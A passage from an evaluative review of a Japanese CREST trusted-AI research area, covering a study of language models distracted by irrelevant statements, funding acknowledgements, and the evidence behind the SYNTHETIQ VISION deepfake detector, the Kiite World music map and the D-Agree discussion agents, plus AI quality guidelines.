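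In *First Heuristic Then Rational*, Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) study longer reasoning by looking only at what models write. They gave four models arithmetic puzzles in which one person has five apples, another has two more, and so on, and added an irrelevant statement to each. In some puzzles that statement resembled the question, for example by mentioning Judy's mother when the question was about Judy.

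On 76 problems adapted from GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, every model used the irrelevant statement more often when it had this resemblance. PaLM 2's rate rose from 18.4% to 57.9%, and GPT-4's rose from 21.1% to 35.5%. On simpler artificial puzzles, GPT-4 almost never used such a statement, and GPT-3.5 used it slightly less often than an ordinary irrelevant statement.

The main experiment used artificial puzzles that take five steps to solve. The researchers supplied the correct steps up to some point and checked whether the model next chose the relevant statement or a tempting but irrelevant one. Models chose the irrelevant statement more often when more steps remained, and this pattern was clearest in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Aoki and colleagues infer that models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on surface cues until they are close to the answer. If so, the early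 steps of a written solution would be the least trustworthy, though the experiment cannot show what inside the model caused its choices. The models in all three papers date from 2024 or earlier and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the methods will probably stay useful longer than the specific results.

### Who paid for the papers

Four of the five papers described in most detail here acknowledge CREST, always alongside other funders.

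| Paper | CREST grants | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Shiraishi and colleagues, 2024 | JPMJCR21D3, JPMJCR22N2 | KAKENHI, JST Moonshot, JST AIP Acceleration Research, NEDO, RIKEN |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | JPMJCR21D3, JPMJCR22N2 | KAKENHI, RIKEN |
| Heinzerling and Inui | JPMJCR20D2 | KAKENHI |
| Aoki and colleagues | JPMJCR20D2 | KAKENHI, JST SPRING, JST BOOST |
| El-Shangiti and colleagues | None listed | None listed |

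KAKENHI is Japan's main system of competitive research grants, and NEDO is a public agency for energy and industrial technology. The preprint by El-Shangiti and colleagues has no acknowledgements, so the evidence for its connection to CREST is Inui's annual report, which cites it as "Oumer et al." but does not list it among the representative papers.

Acknowledgements do not show how much each grant contributed. The 2024 attention paper lists seven numbered grants as well as RIKEN, and it might well have been published without any one of them. Judging by the grant numbers, JPMJCR22N2 belongs to a different CREST area, which could also count the paper among its results. The trusted AI area's total of 576 papers is therefore a better measure of its teams' activity than of what its funding alone produced.

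### Other research

Inui's collaborators also study Japanese grammar with formal logic, and have found that an initial number sways language models' later estimates, as it does people's. Takeuchi's collaborators include medical statisticians who work on clinical trials and brain imaging. Elsewhere in the area, Mahito Sugiyama's team took first and third places in the ROAD-R challenge at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Entrants had to recognise events in driving videos while obeying logical rules, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. The challenge suited the team, which combines machine learning with symbolic reasoning. Its results are a rare case in which the area's work was compared directly with that of outside competitors on the same task.

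## Tools, public services and quality guidelines

Three of the area's teams have turned their research into services with users outside the university. Isao Echizen's team licenses SYNTHETIQ VISION, which detects fake videos of faces. Masataka Goto's team runs the music site Kiite World with a company, and Takayuki Ito's team developed D-Agree, a platform where software agents moderate online discussions. Aizawa counts all three as research that has already reached society. They have users, but there is much less evidence on how well they work or whether people are right to trust them.

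### SYNTHETIQ VISION

A customer's software uploads a video over the internet and gets back a copy marked with the verdict. One part of the system queues requests and another processes them. A neural network trained on many real and fake faces produces the verdict. In a 2025 poster for the National Institute of Informatics (NII), Yasuda, Furuhashi and colleagues explain that the network looks for traces typical of generated images and also works on people who were not in the training data. According to JST's *First Practical Application of Deep Fake Video Detection Technology in Japan* (2025), the network remains somewhat reliable when a video is compressed or low-resolution.

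The best-known customer is CyberAgent, an internet company that makes official 3D doubles of celebrities for commercials and events. It bought a licence in 2022 and uses the detector to find videos in which someone has tampered with a double's face. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) announced this in *AIが生成したフェイク顔映像を自動判定するプログラム「SYNTHETIQ VISION」をタレントのDeepfake映像検知に採用* (2023) as the first practical use of such a detector in Japan. By November 2024, when Echizen gave a talk on the work, another Japanese company had licensed the detector for online identity checks and several more were paying for it. NII (2023) had also invited companies to run the licensing business.

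The poster reports over 90% accuracy on the team's own evaluation data, without separating missed fakes from false alarms. The difference matters when fakes are rare. Suppose the detector is wrong about 10% of real videos and 10% of fakes, and that 10 of the 10,000 videos on a site are fake. It would catch 9 of the fakes and wrongly flag 999 real videos, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged videos would be fake. That share would be much higher for a company that checks only videos it already finds suspicious.

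*Generation and detection of fake media* (Echizen, 2025) reports a broader test on more than ten large deepfake datasets. DINOv2, an image model trained on unlabelled pictures, detected fakes more accurately than the older EVA-CLIP. Echizen expects the result to help improve detection services already in use, but the test compared candidate models and did not evaluate the licensed product.

Any such test also goes out of date as new generators appear. Echizen said in the talk that detectors need regular retraining, which is expensive to do without losing accuracy on older fakes. Many research datasets also fail to reflect real conditions. JStories' *As deepfake scams spread, a Japanese institute builds detectors to catch them* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark of fakes found in the real world, on which established detectors lost roughly 45 to 50% of their accuracy. The article gives no result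 for SYNTHETIQ VISION. The team has started on both problems. Echizen's annual report for fiscal 2024 lists a paper on choosing new examples for continued training and mentions a pilot for XFinch, an experiment meant to test whether deepfake detection is effective.

According to JStories, an update in June 2026 added fake disaster images, such as floods and collapsed buildings, to the detector, which had until then handled only faces. The detector is also becoming part of a national platform against disinformation, which a nine-member consortium led by Fujitsu is building and testing with fact-checkers and government offices. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications eventually wants to open detection to the public and use the fakes people submit to improve the models. JStories calls the program open source and free, which is hard to reconcile with the paid licences in Echizen's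 slides unless different versions have different terms.

The detector came only partly from this research area. It goes back to MesoNet, a compact network that Echizen and colleagues published in 2018, two years before the area opened. JST also credits Junichi Yamagishi's project on voice cloning, which belonged to a different CREST area, and a separate JST grant that paid for turning the research into a software package.

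### Kiite World

Kiite World is a free website for discovering songs made with singing-voice software such as VOCALOID. Crypton Future Media, the company behind the virtual singer Hatsune Miku, developed it with the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), where Goto works. It opened in July 2023 as an extension of Kiite, a recommendation service that dates from 2019, before the research area began.

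Kiite World shows every song on a map and places each user's "home" close to the songs they will probably like. Most recommendation systems show a list of songs without showing how they work. Tsukuda, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Kiite World*, explain how the system makes the map. It builds a network that links listeners to the songs they like, songs to their creators, and songs to others that sound similar. From this network, it learns a list of numbers for each listener and each song. To score a song for a listener, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

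A program called UMAP then converts these lists into positions on the map. UMAP normally uses ordinary distance, but the team had it use the recommendation score to place high-scoring songs near the user. The team also starts each day's calculation from the previous day's map, because UMAP otherwise begins from random positions, which would move everything overnight. In a test on one day's data, songs moved by an average of 0.003 with this change and 0.335 without it, on a map one unit wide.

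Users can give a recommended song a thumbs up or down, or add songs to their favourites and playlists. The system learns from these choices and updates the recommendations and the map every day.

The launch announcement, Crypton Future Media, AIST and JST's *音楽推薦に基づくマップ上で好みの楽曲を共有できる音楽発掘サービス「Kiite World」を公開* (2023), presents the map as an advance in explainable AI because it makes the recommender's internal state visible. The explanation is partial because the team left the axes and genres unlabelled so that people would explore without preconceptions. Users can see that a song is close to their home on the map, but not whether it is there because of its sound, its creator or the tastes of similar listeners.

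Tsukuda and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 2,493 users over the first seven months to find out whether the site's social features led people to songs further from their usual tastes. Users can publish a playlist as a "world" for others to visit, listen in sync with someone else, or attend events where one user plays songs for the rest.

| How the user was listening | Average distance from home to liked songs | Effect size (r) compared with exploring alone |
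|---|---|---|
| Alone, on the map of all songs | 0.184 | |
| Alone, in another user's world | 0.220 | 0.147 |
| In step with another user | 0.241 | 0.252 |
| At an event | 0.213 | 0.131 |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, since a common rule of thumb treats an r of 0.1 as small and 0.3 as medium. They are not just due to more adventurous people using the social features, because the distance also rose among the 126 users who liked songs both alone on the full map and in other people's worlds, from 0.204 to 0.223, with an effect size of 0.098.

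However, the site's design probably explains some of this. On the full map, users start at their own home, while in someone else's world they start at that person's home and see only that person's songs. They would tend to like more distant songs because those were the ones available. The study is still much larger than most tests of music maps, which often rely on about ten recruited participants. It also shows that people valued the social features. Users held 231 events with an average of 13 participants, who stayed for about 85% of the time left after they joined.

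Goto's CREST project is about trusted recommendation, but the study does not test whether the map helps people understand the recommendations or trust the system more appropriately. Kiite World was still available in 2026. An AIST flyer from that year gives the number of songs on Kiite as over 590,000.

### D-Agree

D-Agree hosts written discussions in which software agents do some of a human moderator's work. In the main Afghan experiment, the agent used argument mining, which picks out the claims and reasons in what people write. AGREEBIT, a start-up that Ito co-founded, sells D-Agree as an online service to local governments, schools and large companies. Aizawa and the evaluators both described its use as growing in early 2025, but their accounts don't show how widely people were using it in 2026.

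The team's discussion system attracted attention in August 2021, when American troops left Kabul. Ito's team and a partner company kept it running, hid users' names for their safety, and collected people's complaints, worries and requests for advice. They passed these on to UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for human settlements.

Ito's team has also run four social experiments in Indonesia and Afghanistan, each with 20 to 200 people. Aizawa's self-report gives no separate results for Indonesia. The most detailed evidence comes from Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, who tested the contact hypothesis in *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (2024). The hypothesis is that prejudice falls when members of different groups meet under the right conditions. Meeting online is safer and easier where groups live apart, but earlier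 research in Afghanistan suggested that unsupervised contact could make anxiety and stereotypes worse.

*Unveiling the Power of AI*, the researchers' own account of the study, describes a randomised trial with 128 Pashtun, Tajik and Hazara participants. Each discussion group had two Pashtuns and two members of the other ethnic groups. Some groups had no agent, and the others had an agent in one of three settings. The researchers took measurements at three points. Participants in groups with an agent contributed more ideas and wrote longer opinions, and their prejudice and anxiety towards other ethnic groups fell more than in groups without one.

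Aizawa's summary makes the stronger claim that prejudice and anxiety rose when no agent moderated the discussion. For anyone planning to use the platform, an agent is a useful extra if attitudes improve even without one, but if attitudes get worse without one, an unmoderated forum could do harm.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of participants, because people who talk to each other do not provide independent evidence. There were 32 groups, or eight per condition if the researchers divided them evenly. The study compared the agent only with having no moderator, so it did not test whether the agent did better or worse than a person. The researchers argue that moderators whom both sides trust are extremely hard to find in Afghanistan, which makes this comparison more reasonable there than it would be for a Japanese town council.

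Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito (2024), in *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving*, studied discussions in five Afghan cities and also found benefits from an AI moderator. Both papers are about how people treat each other and how much they contribute. Aizawa lists a further aim for the project, to demonstrate that society accepts and trusts the AI, but lower ethnic prejudice is not evidence of that.

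### Other code and data

Most teams have released something less polished than these services. Shohei Shimizu's team publishes code and tutorials for causal discovery, which uses data to work out which variables influence which others. Analysts usually have to draw the graph of these influences themselves, and often do not know enough to do it. JST CREST's *Causal discovery and its applications for reliable AI* lists four partners who apply the methods to toxicity in wildlife, preventive health care, insomnia and support for young researchers. The preventive-care study uses health-insurance records covering about 400,000 people a year. Users of the code need to be careful because many methods of this kind assume that no unmeasured factor affects two of the variables.

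Echizen's team has a project website with programs and datasets. In fiscal 2024 it built a dataset for studying propaganda, identified ten communication techniques and proposed a way to detect them. This work seems connected to *Paladin*, a 2025 paper from the team on the intentions behind political advertising videos. The team also found a way to hide information about a person's real face in a video, so that software can restore the face after someone swaps it for another.

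Shinya Takamaeda's team releases its software early as open source, and some of its repositories have more than 100 stars on GitHub. Stars measure attention rather than use, but companies in Japan and abroad have also approached the team for technical advice or joint research.

### Stating the limits

All three services were already in use in 2025, when the evaluators asked the teams, in JST's evaluation report, to state the definitions, conditions and guarantees behind their results, along with precautions on use. They also wanted the explanations to reach policymakers and the public. It would be unfair to expect the services to follow this request exactly, but users would need most of the information anyway.

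SYNTHETIQ VISION comes closest. The 2025 poster included a notice to users that the detector handled only faces, along with an accuracy figure and the kind of data behind it. The main omissions are the false-alarm rate and a warning that accuracy may fall on new kinds of fake. Echizen discussed the latter problem openly with specialists in 2024, so the warning would be easy to add.

Kiite World's developers explain in detail how recommendations work, but neither the launch announcement nor the 2026 paper defines trust or sets out what the map cannot show. This is a minor problem for a free music site, where a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes. It would matter more if the developers used the technology for other kinds of media, as they plan to, particularly for news.

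D-Agree is the tool that most needs a statement of which kinds of dispute and group its agents are suitable for, because local governments may use its discussions to make decisions. Aizawa's self-report describes D-Agree's customers and the Afghan findings but does not include this information. The advisers had already asked Ito's team in 2023 how anyone could objectively judge whether one consensus is better than another, which a buyer would also want to know.

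Ichiro Takeuchi's papers on selective inference set a better example, because they state the assumption behind their guarantee and report what happens when that assumption fails. It is harder to be this precise about a public service than about a statistical test, but the services could at least report their known failures in the same way.

### Quality guidelines

Japan already has guidance on how to make and document claims about AI quality. AIST publishes the *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, which sets quality goals and development processes for products and services that use machine learning. According to AIST's Continuum Computing Trustworthiness Research Group, the third English edition came out in January 2023 and the fourth Japanese edition in December 2023. The group behind the guideline also offers Qunomon, an open set of tools for testing AI quality, and takes part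 in international standardisation. Other Japanese guidance includes the QA4AI consortium's guidelines and a guideline for multimodal AI that NEDO and AIST announced in May 2026.

AIST's *Quality assurance for AI/CPS software* explains why ordinary software methods are not enough. Engineers usually list the risks in advance and deal with each one, but they cannot foresee every situation a system will meet in an open environment. They also cannot check a trained model by inspecting its structure, as they can with a conventional program. AIST therefore planned to work with industry to sort quality requirements into categories or levels. In the short term, it was willing to give up some AI performance for safety. By this reasoning, a deepfake detector that guards bank accounts should meet stricter requirements than one that looks for altered celebrity videos, even if both run the same software.

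The research area and the guideline share some people and institutions. Goto works at AIST, and Toshihiro Kamishima, a machine-learning specialist, worked there when he became one of Aizawa's advisers. Another adviser, Hironori Washizaki of Waseda University, is a software engineer. NII, where Aizawa and Echizen work, is a partner in AIST's quality-assurance project. None of this shows that the area itself contributed to the guideline, since large institutes run many unrelated projects and advisers do other work.

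The documented contacts are less direct. Echizen gave the November 2024 talk at AIST's third symposium on quality management, but the slides are about deepfakes and do not mention the guideline. In the sister PRESTO area, Masaki Waga of Kyoto University works on the closely related problem of combining quality assurance with explanation. One of Waga's methods searches a system's logs for evidence that it has treated people unfairly. Waga's annual report for fiscal 2024 does not mention any guideline.

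The clearest link is the area's special session on AI governance and quality guidelines, where outside experts explained the latest developments to the researchers. Aizawa does not describe any knowledge passing from the area to the guidelines. The self-report and the evaluation both list achievements generously, but neither mentions a contribution to a guideline. An individual member might still have helped write one, which the guidelines' lists of authors and committee members could show.

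The evaluators evidently thought one session was too little, since they wanted more advice from quality-assurance specialists even though Washizaki was already on the panel. Such advice would also be a practical way to meet their request about limits, because people who write quality guidelines have experience turning research results into claims that a buyer can check.
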